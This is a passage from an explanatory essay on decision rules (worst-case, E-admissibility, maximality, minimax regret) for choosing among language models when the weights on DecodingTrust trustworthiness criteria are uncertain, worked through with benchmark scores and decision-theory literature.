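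GPT-3.5 wins for any cap from about 15.3% to 46%, not just at 30%. Below that range, the weights are so nearly equal that Llama-2 wins. Between about 46% and 54%, GPT-4 wins by at most half a point, because at a 50% cap only each model's two lowest scores count, and GPT-4's are slightly higher on average. Above 54%, GPT-3.5 wins again.

A model's worst-case score over the contamination class around equal weights is (1 − ε) times its plain average plus ε times its lowest single score.

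| ε | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5 | 69.2 | **74.7** |
| 0.10 | 69.9 | 66.4 | **71.3** |
| 0.20 | 67.4 | 63.6 | **67.9** |
| 0.30 | **64.8** | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| 0.50 | **59.7** | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| 1 | **47.0** | 41.0 | 40.6 |

When more than 4.7% of the weight is left open, some permitted weighting puts GPT-3.5 ahead of Llama-2. A cautious evaluator would still choose Llama-2 until the open share reached 26% (ε = 0.26), and would then switch to GPT-3.5.

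Developers already use versions of the rule inside language models. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly recalculates the worst-case weights while a model generates text and steers the output to improve whichever objective is doing worst. The method is meant for critical objectives that should not fall below a certain level. In tests, it achieved higher worst-case rewards than the comparison methods.

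### Is there a principled case for pessimism?

The best-known defence comes from economics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) starts from Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns. The first holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn explains this, because if black is less than 50% likely, red must be more than 50% likely. People would have this preference if they considered a set of probabilities and judged each bet by its lowest expected payoff across that set.

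Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences fit the worst-case rule, for some convex set of probabilities, exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are consistent.
- Small enough changes in probability do not overturn a strict preference.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Mixing two options in the same proportion with a third whose payoff is equally good in every state does not change which is preferred (*certainty independence*).
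- If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (*uncertainty aversion*).

The fourth axiom is weaker than the corresponding axiom of ordinary expected utility, which allows the third option to be anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger axiom ignores hedging.

An evaluator can hedge by splitting conversations between models. Suppose the hospital sends a random quarter of its conversations to Llama-2 and the rest to GPT-3.5, and each criterion's score is the weighted average of the two models' scores. Under the 30% cap, the lowest score of this mixture is 62.9, compared with 59.5 for GPT-3.5 alone. Llama-2 does worse than GPT-3.5 under this rule, yet mixing it in improves the result, which the stronger axiom would forbid. However, the hospital may not want a patient's protection to depend on chance, and an attacker could keep starting conversations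 until one reached the weaker model.

Mixing does not always help. Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer, in *Decision Theory Meets Linear Optimization Beyond Computation*, look for the probabilities under which the best option does as badly as possible. If one option is strictly best under those probabilities, it has a better worst case than any other option or mixture.

The theorem provides only a limited defence of the rule. It does not determine which weightings belong in the set. An ordinary Bayesian with a single weighting also satisfies all five axioms, so accepting them does not commit anyone to pessimism. The urn has a real composition that the bettor does not know, but an evaluator whose values conflict may have no corresponding fact to be ignorant of. If so, the reason for hedging has to be a desire for balance between priorities.

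### What the rule ignores

Consider two models with scores of (50, 50) and (49, 95) on two criteria. If every weighting is allowed, the worst-case rule favours the first, because its lowest possible score is 50 and the second's is 49. The evaluator gives up 45 points on one criterion to gain one point on the other. *MINT* (2026), a training method that ranks a chatbot's candidate replies by the lower of two reward scores, also ignores the higher score in its initial ranking. Several replies often share the same lower score, so the method breaks ties by the sum of the two. This would rank (50, 95) above (50, 50), but (49, 95) would still lose because its lower score is 49 and there is no tie to break.

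The usual reply is that the weight set is at fault, because the first model wins only if the set includes weightings that give the second criterion almost no weight. If that criterion must have at least 2.2% of the weight, the second model wins. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, make a related point about probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory does not require the set over which a person takes the minimum to contain every probability distribution compatible with the information. Taking the minimum over all of them is an extreme attitude, and the person can adopt a smaller set.

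Another problem with the worst-case rule is that it compares each model's lowest score, and those scores come from different weightings. GPT-3.5's 59.5 comes from a weighting that emphasises toxicity and privacy, while Llama-2's 51.7 comes from one that emphasises machine ethics and misleading examples. As a result, the difficulty of each test affects the choice. If the toxicity test had been harder, lowering all three models' scores by 20 points, and the machine ethics test easier, raising all three by 13, the gap between any two models would be the same as before under every weighting. Yet under the 30% cap the worst-case rule would switch to Llama-2, by 54.0 to 53.5. An evaluator should therefore use the rule only if the scores mean something in absolute terms, for instance because the ends of each scale mark unacceptable and ideal performance. Minimax regret avoids this particular problem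 because it uses the gaps between models.

### Between the average and the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise in which the evaluator first decides how far a model's worst case may fall below the best achievable one, then chooses the model with the best average among those that qualify. Under the 30% cap, the best worst case is GPT-3.5's 59.5. Llama-2's is 7.8 points lower, but its average is 2.3 points higher. An evaluator who allows a shortfall of at least 7.8 points therefore chooses Llama-2, and a stricter one chooses GPT-3.5.

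Another version gives each model the score

α × (score at the central weights) + (1 − α) × (lowest score),

where α, which has nothing to do with the Dirichlet parameters, is the evaluator's trust in the central weights. In the example of (50, 50) and (49, 95), with equal weights at the centre, the second model wins as soon as α exceeds 4.3%. Jansen and colleagues show that if the lowest score is taken over all possible weights, this formula is the same as the worst-case rule on a contamination class with ε = 1 − α. The 26% threshold therefore has a second interpretation: Llama-2 is the better choice for anyone whose trust in equal weights is above 74%.

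Gajdos and colleagues derive a formula of the same form from axioms. Its central point is a kind of geometric centre of the set, and its ε measures the person's aversion to imprecision, so the formula separates how little evaluators know from how cautious they are. With the 30% cap as the set, the centre is again equal weights, and GPT-3.5 overtakes Llama-2 when ε exceeds 22%. Two evaluators who accept the same cap can therefore choose different models. Llama-2 does better at equal weights, but a sufficiently cautious evaluator will choose GPT-3.5 because its worst result within the cap is less bad.

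## Keeping every model that some weighting favours

The worst-case rule selects one model based only on unfavourable weightings. An evaluator can instead treat the weight set as everything that is known about the weights and keep every model that the set gives no reason to reject. The resulting shortlist may contain one model or several.

### Four tests for rejecting a model

Decision theorists use four main tests, listed here from the most lenient to the strictest:

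- *Pareto optimality* rejects a model if some rival scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. It makes no use of the weight set.
- *Interval dominance* rejects a model if its highest weighted score over the weight set is below some rival's lowest.
- *Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley favours, rejects a model if a single rival has a higher weighted score under every weighting in the set.
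- *E-admissibility*, Levi's test from earlier, rejects a model unless it comes first under at least one weighting in the set. The E stands for "expectation".

Troffaes proves that, once the dominated options are removed, each test keeps every option that the next one keeps. Interval dominance is lenient because it compares one model's best case with another's worst case, which usually come from different weightings.

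The table shows the test results for all eight DecodingTrust models under three weight sets. The last column uses the mixture around equal weights that gives every criterion at least 10%. Falcon, MPT, RedPajama and Vicuna are open models with about seven billion parameters each.

| Test | Any weights | 30% cap | Every weight at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | All but Alpaca | All but Alpaca | All but Alpaca |
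| Interval dominance | All but Alpaca | All but Alpaca | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2, MPT |
| Maximality | All but Alpaca | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2, Vicuna | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 |
| E-admissibility | All but Alpaca and Vicuna | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 | GPT-3.5, Llama-2 |

In the last column, MPT passes interval dominance because its highest score, 69.8, is above Llama-2's lowest, 67.9. But MPT fails maximality because Llama-2 scores more than nine points higher under every weighting in that set. GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 under some weightings in the set and higher than Llama-2 under others, but no weighting puts it above both, so it passes maximality but fails E-admissibility.

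### Testing E-admissibility with a linear program

To find out whether model m is E-admissible, the evaluator looks for a weighting that puts it first. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that spreadsheet software can solve:

maximise t

subject to S(m, w) − S(k, w) ≥ t for every rival k,

with w in the weight set.

The unknowns are the eight weights and t, the model's lead over its closest rival. If the largest possible t is zero or more, the model is E-admissible, and the solution includes a weighting under which it comes first or ties for first. If the largest t is negative, its size is the smallest margin by which the model trails under any weighting. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) gives a more general program that also covers cases between E-admissibility and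 maximality.

According to Troffaes, n options require n linear programs for E-admissibility, n² − n for maximality and 2n for interval dominance. For eight models, that means 8, 56 and 16 programs, which any computer can solve immediately. For a leaderboard of 4,576 models, maximality would require almost 21 million. Troffaes therefore suggests running interval dominance first, because it never removes a model that either stricter test would keep.

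### Why Vicuna never wins

With any weights allowed, Vicuna's largest t is −2.9. Vicuna comes closest to first place when adversarial robustness has about 74% of the weight and fairness has the rest. It then scores 61.0, and GPT-4 and Llama-2 tie at 63.9.

The evaluator can also confirm this without a solver, by comparing Vicuna with a mix of 40% GPT-3.5 and 60% Llama-2.

| Criterion | Vicuna | Mix |
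|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 28.0 | 66.8 |
| Stereotype bias | 81.0 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial robustness | 52.2 | 53.3 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 59.1 | 74.9 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | 58.0 | 65.8 |
| Privacy | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| Machine ethics | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Fairness | 85.5 | 91.0 |

The mix is ahead of Vicuna on all eight criteria, so its weighted score is higher whatever the weights. That score is an average of GPT-3.5's and Llama-2's scores, so at least one of the two models must score as high as the mix. Under every weighting, then, either GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 beats Vicuna. The hospital doesn't have to use both models for this to hold.

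However, neither model beats Vicuna under every weighting. Vicuna is ahead of GPT-3.5 on privacy and fairness, and ahead of Llama-2 on adversarial robustness, adversarial demonstrations and machine ethics. It is therefore maximal, even though no weighting makes it best. It remains maximal under any cap above about 26.5%, including the 30% cap.

### The limits of comparing models in pairs

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, includes a small example in which the rules give very different results. There are two possible states, and the first has a probability between 25% and 75%. Option f pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, option g pays 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and option h pays 0.4 in both.

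The worst-case rule chooses h, since f and g could each have an expected payoff as low as 0.25. E-admissibility rejects h and keeps f and g, because at every probability at least one of them has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more. Maximality keeps all three. The worst-case rule can therefore select an option that does not have the highest expected payoff under any probability in the set.

Whether h is a reasonable choice depends partly on whether mixing is possible. Choosing between f and g by tossing a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state, which is better than h. Schervish and colleagues prove that every option that is not E-admissible is beaten in this way, by a mixture with a higher expected payoff in every state, provided that the set of probabilities includes its own boundary. If mixing is impossible, a cautious evaluator still has a reason to choose h, because it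 guarantees 0.4, even though h is not the best option under any of the permitted probabilities.

Vicuna's lowest weighted score under the 30% cap is 44.3, compared with 59.5 for GPT-3.5, so it also loses under the worst-case rule.

If the set of probabilities leaves out part of its boundary, comparing options in pairs can keep an option that is not best under any probabilities in the set, even when mixing is allowed. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three states in which one option ties with two others for best only when the probabilities are exactly 20%, 40% and 40%. E-admissibility keeps that option only if the set contains this point, while maximality, which compares options in pairs, keeps it either way.

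This shows that someone's choices between pairs of options do not always reveal which probabilities they consider possible, which matters for the theory of preference. It matters little when evaluating AI models, because weight sets leave out boundary points only when someone insists on a strict comparison, such as that privacy matters more than toxicity. Replacing "more" with "at least as much" removes the problem.

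### What 100 million random weightings can find

Steinle's experiments seem to conflict with the table above. In up to 100 million random draws, only four of the seven Pareto-optimal DecodingTrust models ever came first. Steinle finds this surprising, arguing that the set of sampled winners converges to the Pareto set as the number of draws grows.

Sampling weightings can find only models that are best under some weighting, so it can never find Vicuna. With more draws, the models found approach the set of models that are best across a region of weightings with nonzero volume. This set is the same as the Pareto set only if no mixture of other models beats a Pareto-optimal model.

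The same thing happened to Ernie on TrustLLM. Ernie is Pareto optimal on the win shares that Steinle used as scores in the second round of sampling. But a mix of 25% GPT-4, 50% the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 25% the small Llama-3 beats it on all six criteria, so Ernie could not have won in that round, however many draws were taken.

Jansen and colleagues make a similar slip when they say that every undominated option is E-admissible if every probability is allowed. Their paper contains a counterexample with the same payoffs as options f, g and h above.

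Each of the remaining DecodingTrust models wins under only a very small share of weightings. For each model, the table gives one such weighting and the number of wins expected from the published scores if all weightings are equally likely.

| Model | A weighting under which it wins | Expected wins in 100 million draws |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 70% fairness, 30% machine ethics | About 370 |
| MPT | 60% fairness, 38% adversarial demonstrations, 2% stereotype bias | About 16 |
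| RedPajama | 60% fairness, 40% adversarial demonstrations | Fewer than 0.1 |
| Vicuna | None | 0 |

All three winners need at least 45% of the weight on fairness, where they score 100. Llama-2 also scores 100 there and is better at almost everything else. MPT's only advantage over it is 2.8 points on adversarial demonstrations. With 40% of the weight on that criterion, MPT gains 1.1 points, but moving 3% of the weight from fairness to toxicity cancels the gain. MPT wins only if six weights are all small, which rarely happens in random draws.

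Steinle's fourth winner was therefore probably Falcon. On the published scores, MPT should also have won at least once, since a model with 16 expected wins would almost certainly get one. Perhaps the largest DecodingTrust run had fewer than 100 million draws, or the experiment used slightly different scores or parameters from those in the paper. Other DecodingTrust figures in the paper also differ slightly from its score table.

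Steinle concludes that models which never win should not count as trustworthy, because only exceptionally narrow preferences would favour them. This fairly describes RedPajama, whose 0.2-point advantage over MPT on adversarial demonstrations is also well within sampling error. The case against Vicuna is stronger than Steinle's conclusion suggests, because no preferences favour it. Unlike sampling, the linear program can distinguish a model that very few preferences favour from one that none do.

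### How much of the weight set favours a model

E-admissibility does not distinguish a model that is best under a single unusual weighting from one that is best under almost every weighting. Acceptability does, but it needs a probability distribution over the weights. Jansen and colleagues propose two measures that need only the weight set.

The *maximal extent* of an option is the greatest distance between two weightings under which it is best. One version measures distance by the largest change in any single weight. The *uniform extent* is the size of the largest cube-like region, centred on some weighting, in which the option is always best. Jansen and colleagues suggest treating the set of weightings as the opinions of a committee of experts. The maximal extent is then the furthest two experts can disagree while both still recommend the option.

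In one of their examples, the first of two states has a probability between 30% and 80%. An option that yields 1 in the first state is best when that probability is at least 50%, so its maximal extent is 0.30 and its uniform extent is 0.15. An option that yields 1 in the second state is best when the first state's probability is between 30% and 50%, so its maximal extent is 0.20 and its uniform extent is 0.10.

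With more criteria the two measures can disagree, and Falcon is an extreme case. It can win with as little as 46% of the weight on fairness, and it ties for first when fairness has all the weight. Its maximal extent is therefore 0.54, although it wins with only about four in every million weightings. Its winning region is long but extremely thin, and its uniform extent is below 0.03. An evaluator should look at both measures, as Jansen and colleagues recommend, or at the uniform extent if only one is practical.

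Jansen and colleagues also measure how close a maximal option comes to being E-admissible. An option is maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert on the committee prefers it to that rival. These can be different experts with very different opinions. An option is E-admissible if a single expert prefers it to all the rivals. *Eε-admissibility* lies in between and allows different experts for different rivals only if their opinions are within a distance ε of each other.

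Jansen and colleagues apply these ideas to an investor choosing among ten stocks under five economic scenarios. The worst-case rule picks stock 8, but only stocks 7 and 9 are E-admissible. Stock 9 has the larger maximal extent (0.20 against 0.15), while their uniform extents are equal at 0.025. Stock 8 is maximal, and becomes admissible once ε reaches 0.01. They say one could argue for stock 8 because it is nearly E-admissible and has the best worst case. That seems sensible when the probabilities are rough estimates, because a change of 0.01 is far smaller than the error in most expert judgments.

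### Comparing models across many datasets

The tests so far use one score per criterion. If the evaluator has results from many datasets, some on scales where only the order of the results is meaningful, averaging them into a single score may not make sense. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a shortlist for that situation. It uses *generalized stochastic dominance* (GSD), which *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) used to compare classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories.

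The method considers every utility function that never falls when all the scores rise and that reflects the size of differences on criteria where size is meaningful. One classifier dominates another if its expected utility across datasets is at least as high under every such function. The *GSD-front* contains each classifier that no other classifier strictly dominates.

A small example shows how this differs from Pareto optimality. Two classifiers have results on four equally likely datasets, each with an accuracy and a speed:

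- The first scores 0.75 (slow), 0.85 (fast), 0.91 (fast) and 0.96 (slow).
- The second scores 0.99 (slow), 0.91 (fast), 0.85 (fast) and 0.75 (slow).

Each model is more accurate on two datasets, so both are Pareto optimal when compared dataset by dataset. But ignoring which dataset each result came from, their results differ only in that the second has a 0.99 where the first has a 0.96. The second therefore dominates, and the GSD-front excludes the first. Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD-front is never larger than the Pareto front.

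Because the datasets are only a sample, the researchers add a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that some rival dominates the classifier in the wider population of datasets. They compare the classifier with each rival and conclude that it is in the front only if they can reject dominance by every rival. They also calculate how many of the datasets could come from an entirely different source before the result stops being significant.

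They tried this on seven classifiers, comparing accuracy, training time and prediction time across 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning results. The Pareto front contained all seven, while the GSD-front in the sample contained three: random forest, a decision tree called CART, and k-nearest neighbours.

The support vector machine was then tested against six rival classifiers. At the 5% level, it belonged to the front of a group containing it and four of those rivals, and this would still hold if 7 of the 80 datasets were unrepresentative. The group excluded CART and logistic regression, and CART dominated the support vector machine in the sample, so the result gives no reason to prefer the support vector machine to CART.

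Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, applied the method to language models. They took 50 prompts from Wikipedia and news articles and compared human continuations with those of Qwen 2.5 under five decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing the next word. They judged the texts by an automatic quality score and by blind ratings from two of the researchers. They used only the order of the ratings, since the step from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale may not equal the step from 3 to 4.

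Human text was in the GSD-front at the 5% level. This conclusion is weak, because it means only that no decoding strategy dominated human writing, and human writing had the highest average on all three criteria. It is also fragile, because two unrepresentative prompts out of 50 would have been enough to overturn it. Results from a few dozen prompts are likely to be similarly fragile.

The GSD-front shares a weakness with maximality. It compares options in pairs, so a model like Vicuna could stay in the front even though no single utility function makes it best. If differences are meaningful on every criterion, as weighted scores assume, the compatible utility functions are essentially the weighted sums. On the DecodingTrust averages, the GSD-front would then contain the same seven models as the Pareto front. The method is most useful when some criteria are only ordinal, such as expert ratings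 or legal risk categories.

### When several models remain

The most obvious objection to all these tests is that they may not produce a decision. Under the 30% cap, three very different models are E-admissible, and the hospital can buy only one. Defenders reply that the shortlist reflects what the hospital knows, and that any rule that always picks a winner must use something besides the weight set.

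Troffaes also points out that as the weight set shrinks, the shortlists from interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility shrink or stay the same. A panel that agrees on another inequality therefore never brings back a model it has already rejected. The worst-case rule does not guarantee this, and it usually selects a single model even when the evaluator knows nothing about the weights.

If no one can narrow the set any further, the evaluator needs a second rule. Schervish and colleagues note that Levi's theory works this way, applying E-admissibility first and then using further considerations, such as security, to choose among the remaining options. If the second rule is the worst-case rule, the evaluator chooses GPT-3.5 under the 30% cap and Llama-2 under a minimum weight of 10%.

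The order of the steps can affect the result. In Troffaes's coin example, a further bet pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. An evaluator who uses only the worst-case rule picks that bet, but it is not E-admissible. Betting on tails with a 20% chance and taking the cautious bet with an 80% chance has an expected payoff of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. Testing for E-admissibility first rules out the inferior bet.

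### Swaps that end below the start

A more serious objection concerns a series of choices. Suppose a hospital uses a model that scores 60 on privacy and 60 on toxicity, and its weight set gives privacy between 30% and 80% of the weight. A supplier offers to replace the model with one that scores 40 on privacy and 85 on toxicity. If w is the weight of privacy, the new model scores 85 − 45w, which is more than 60 when w is below about 0.56. Both models are E-admissible, so the hospital may accept.

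A year later, another supplier offers a model that scores 55 and 58. Its weighted score is 58 − 3w, which is higher than the current model's 85 − 45w whenever w is above about 0.64. Both models are again E-admissible, so the hospital may swap. If it does, it will have gone from (60, 60) to (55, 58), which is worse on both criteria, even though its rule permitted each swap.

A hospital with fixed weights could not end up with a worse model this way. Each swap would have to raise the weighted score, so the last model would have to score higher than the first, which is impossible when it is worse on everything. E-admissibility allows the loss because the hospital can justify the first swap with one weighting and the second with another.

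The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) uses a similar problem in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue that rational people must have exact probabilities. In the example he made well known, someone is offered two bets on the same claim, one shortly after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain.

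Suppose the person's probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet's expected value then lies between −$5 and $12.50, and the second's between −$7.50 and $10. The person may refuse either bet when it is considered separately, so E-admissibility permits refusing both and giving up a certain $5. It would not permit this if the probability were exact, because the first bet is unfavourable only above 60% and the second only below 40%. Elga holds that a rational person who knows both bets are coming would not refuse both, and concludes that rational people have exact probabilities.

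The arithmetic is the same for weights. Suppose a supplier offers two filters. The first takes 10 points off a model's toxicity score and adds 15 to its privacy score, while the second adds 15 to toxicity and takes 10 off privacy. Installing both adds 5 points to each score, yet an evaluator with a wide enough set of weights may reject each filter when considering them one at a time.

One reply is that the person should choose a plan for the whole sequence. Of the four plans for the two bets, refusing both is worse than accepting both whether the claim is true or false, so every test in this family rules out refusing both. Accepting both is E-admissible because it has the highest expected value for any probability between 40% and 60%. Similarly, a hospital that compared all three models at once would never choose (55, 58).

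The difficulty comes after someone has refused the first bet. They now face only the second and, judging it by itself, they may refuse that one too. To keep to the plan, they must treat a permissible choice as forbidden because they refused the first bet. People with exact probabilities never face this conflict, since the plan with the highest expected value already consists of choices that look best when the time comes. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, disputes the principle about sequences of choices on which Elga's argument depends, and argues that Elga has not made the case for it.

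Another reply adds a rule against any choice that leaves you worse off in every respect than an option you have already passed up. The hospital would then refuse (55, 58) because it once had (60, 60), and the person who refused the first bet would have to take the second. The drawback is that what is permitted depends on past choices. Two hospitals with the same priorities and the same current model could face the same offer, and only one of them would be free to accept it.

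That burden seems acceptable when choosing AI models, because organisations routinely keep records of past purchases and can easily compare each new candidate with every model they have used before. Even if Elga is right that rationality requires acting on a single weighting, his argument gives no way to choose one. An evaluator who picked one arbitrarily would avoid the bad swaps but would have no better reason for preferring Llama-2 to GPT-4.

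Looking back does not always prevent the loss. If the supplier has withdrawn the original model by the time the second offer arrives, refusing (55, 58) leaves the hospital with (40, 85), which may or may not be better. The hospital can protect itself only at the first swap, by asking what it is likely to be offered next and whether it will be able to go back to the original model.

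## Choosing the model with the smallest maximum regret

Under the 30% cap, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 are all E-admissible, so a hospital that accepts only the cap still has to choose between them. It can use minimax regret, which means choosing the model with the smallest maximum regret.

### Pairwise and maximum regret

The *pairwise maximum regret* of model m against a rival k is the largest lead that k can have over m under any weighting in the weight set W:

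R(m, k) = max [S(k, w) − S(m, w)] over all w in W.

If this number is negative, m beats k under every permitted weighting. A model's *maximum regret* is the largest of these numbers across all its rivals, or zero if they are all negative.

Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit the rule to Niehans and to Leonard Savage, who published his version in 1951. In the original setting, people regret an action when they learn the true state of the world and see that another action would have turned out better. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, point out that people began applying the rule to vague preferences much later. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision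 Criterion*, used it for software that recommends products to users who have said only a little about what they want. There, maximum regret is the most a user could lose if an adversary chose the user's preferences from those consistent with everything the user had said.

Maximum regret measures the strongest complaint a hospital could face from someone with permissible priorities who thinks it should have bought a different model. The hospital will not feel regret in Savage's sense, because it will never learn the true weights.

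### Checking only the corners

Because weighted scores are linear, one model's lead over another is always largest at a corner of the weight set, so the evaluator only needs to check the corners. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, give an example with three states, where the third has a probability of at most 30% and is no more likely than the first. One option's lead over another is −5 in the first state, −1 in the second and 5 in the third. Its expected lead is largest at the corner where the states have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, but it is still −0.4 there, so the option trails under every allowed set of probabilities.

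The 30% cap has 280 corners, each with 30% of the weight on three criteria and 10% on a fourth. The evaluator doesn't have to list them. To find GPT-3.5's pairwise maximum regret against Llama-2, it is enough to sort Llama-2's leads and give 0.30 to the three largest (toxicity, privacy and fairness) and 0.10 to the next (stereotype bias):

0.30 × (33.0 + 27.3 + 22.4) + 0.10 × 10.6 = 25.9.

The other pairs work the same way.

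| If the hospital buys | Regret against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 | Against Llama-2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | – | 5.0 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4 | 10.7 | – | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama-2 | 23.0 | 22.6 | – | **23.0** |

If no criterion can receive more than 30% of the weight, Llama-2 has the smallest maximum regret, and none of the other five DecodingTrust models has one below 29. When any weights are allowed, GPT-3.5 has the smallest maximum regret, at 33.0 compared with 45.8 for Llama-2. Agreeing on the 30% cap is therefore enough to change the choice, and Llama-2 remains the choice under any cap up to about 37%.

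Two other small changes would make GPT-3.5 win again. If the panel adds that machine ethics deserves at least as much weight as toxicity, GPT-3.5's maximum regret falls to 18.3 while Llama-2's stays at 23.0. GPT-3.5 also wins if the evaluator rescales every criterion to run from the worst to the best of the eight models and then applies the 30% cap, with a maximum regret of 0.52 against Llama-2's 0.55. The models' scores for adversarial robustness cover only 20 points, so rescaling magnifies the gaps between them, and Llama-2's largest shortfall is then against GPT-4.

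### How the choice differs from those of other rules

Under the same cap, GPT-3.5 is the worst-case choice because its lowest score is higher than Llama-2's. But when toxicity, privacy and fairness get most of the weight, GPT-3.5 scores 67.1 and Llama-2 scores 93.0. That gap doesn't affect the worst-case choice because 67.1 is not GPT-3.5's lowest score.

Minimax regret also gives more sensible answers in two earlier examples. The worst-case rule preferred a model with scores of (50, 50) to one with (49, 95). Their maximum regrets are 45 and 1, so minimax regret picks the second. Counting wins put the balanced model last among models with scores of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (55, 55). Minimax regret picks the balanced model, because its maximum regret is 45 and each of the others has 100.

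However, the rule can choose an option that is not best under any permitted weighting. In the example from Schervish and colleagues, the option that pays 0.4 in both states has a maximum regret of 0.35, while the two E-admissible options each have 0.50. Nakharutai and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the option with the smallest maximum regret is always maximal, meaning no single rival beats it under every permitted weighting. An evaluator who wants an E-admissible model can remove all models that are not E-admissible before applying the rule. This doesn't change the remaining models' regrets, because regret is measured against the best model under each weighting and the removed models are never best.

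Maximum regret is a poor way to rank the runners-up. Under the 30% cap, Vicuna has a lower maximum regret (29.6) than GPT-4 (34.0), even though GPT-4 is the best model under some permitted weightings and Vicuna is never the best. GPT-4's maximum regret is high because Llama-2 is strongest on the criteria where GPT-4 is weakest.

### Asking the question that lowers regret most

A maximum regret of 23.0 points is high, but the evaluator can use the same calculation to choose the next question for the panel. For each possible question, the evaluator works out which model would have the smallest maximum regret after each answer, and what that regret would be. The best question lowers maximum regret the most, and a cautious evaluator judges each question by the answer that would lower it less. After the panel answers, the evaluator adds the new inequality to the weight set and repeats the process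 until the maximum regret is below a tolerance set in advance.

The table shows three questions for a panel that has so far agreed only on the 30% cap.

| Does this deserve at least as much weight? | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, compared with toxicity | Llama-2, 23.0 | Llama-2, 23.0 |
| Machine ethics, compared with toxicity | GPT-3.5, 18.3 | Llama-2, 14.0 |
| Machine ethics and adversarial demonstrations together, compared with toxicity and privacy together | GPT-3.5, 11.3 | Llama-2, 8.4 |

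The first question does not help, because Llama-2's worst weighting gives no weight to privacy or toxicity, so neither answer rules out that weighting. Either answer to the third question cuts the maximum regret by at least half. With a tolerance of 10 points, the evaluator could stop after a "no" but would need to ask another question after a "yes".

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared several ways of choosing questions to reduce regret quickly. Boutilier and colleagues later did the same for products with many features, where the software keeps an upper and a lower bound on how much the user values each combination. One strategy always asks about the value with the widest bounds. It has the best theoretical guarantee because it steadily reduces uncertainty about all the values. But in their tests, a strategy that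 concentrated on the values relevant to the current recommendation worked much better. A third strategy did almost as well with far less computation.

More recently, *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) combined regret-based questions with a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly mixing and altering candidate solutions. On route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, the method needed at most 25 questions, each comparing two solutions. An older interactive method needed 30 to 60 questions on smaller problems with 150 cities and six objectives. A shortlist of eight AI models has far fewer options than these problems, so an evaluator may well need fewer questions, provided that the panel can answer them.

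Real panels also contradict themselves, and one contradictory answer can rule out every weighting. Benabbou and colleagues describe a competing method, NEMO-II, that handles this by discarding the oldest answers until the rest are consistent. For a high-stakes purchase, it would be better to show the panel the conflict and ask again, since the oldest answer may not be the mistaken one.

The same approach works for formulas other than the weighted sum, as long as they are linear in their parameters. One is the Choquet integral, which allows for interactions between criteria. An evaluator who cares about toxicity only when privacy is already good could use it, though it has more parameters to ask about.

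### When an extra model changes the choice

Suppose there are two criteria, any weights are allowed, and two models score (6, 3) and (2, 6). The first has a maximum regret of 3 and the second has one of 4, so the rule picks the first. Then a third model becomes available, with scores of (1, 9).

| Model | Maximum regret with two models | With three |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | **3** | 6 |
| (2, 6) | 4 | **4** |
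| (1, 9) | – | 5 |

Adding the third model makes the rule pick the second model instead of the first, even though no scores or priorities have changed. Decision theorists call this *menu dependence*. Neither a weighted score with fixed weights nor the worst-case rule has this problem.

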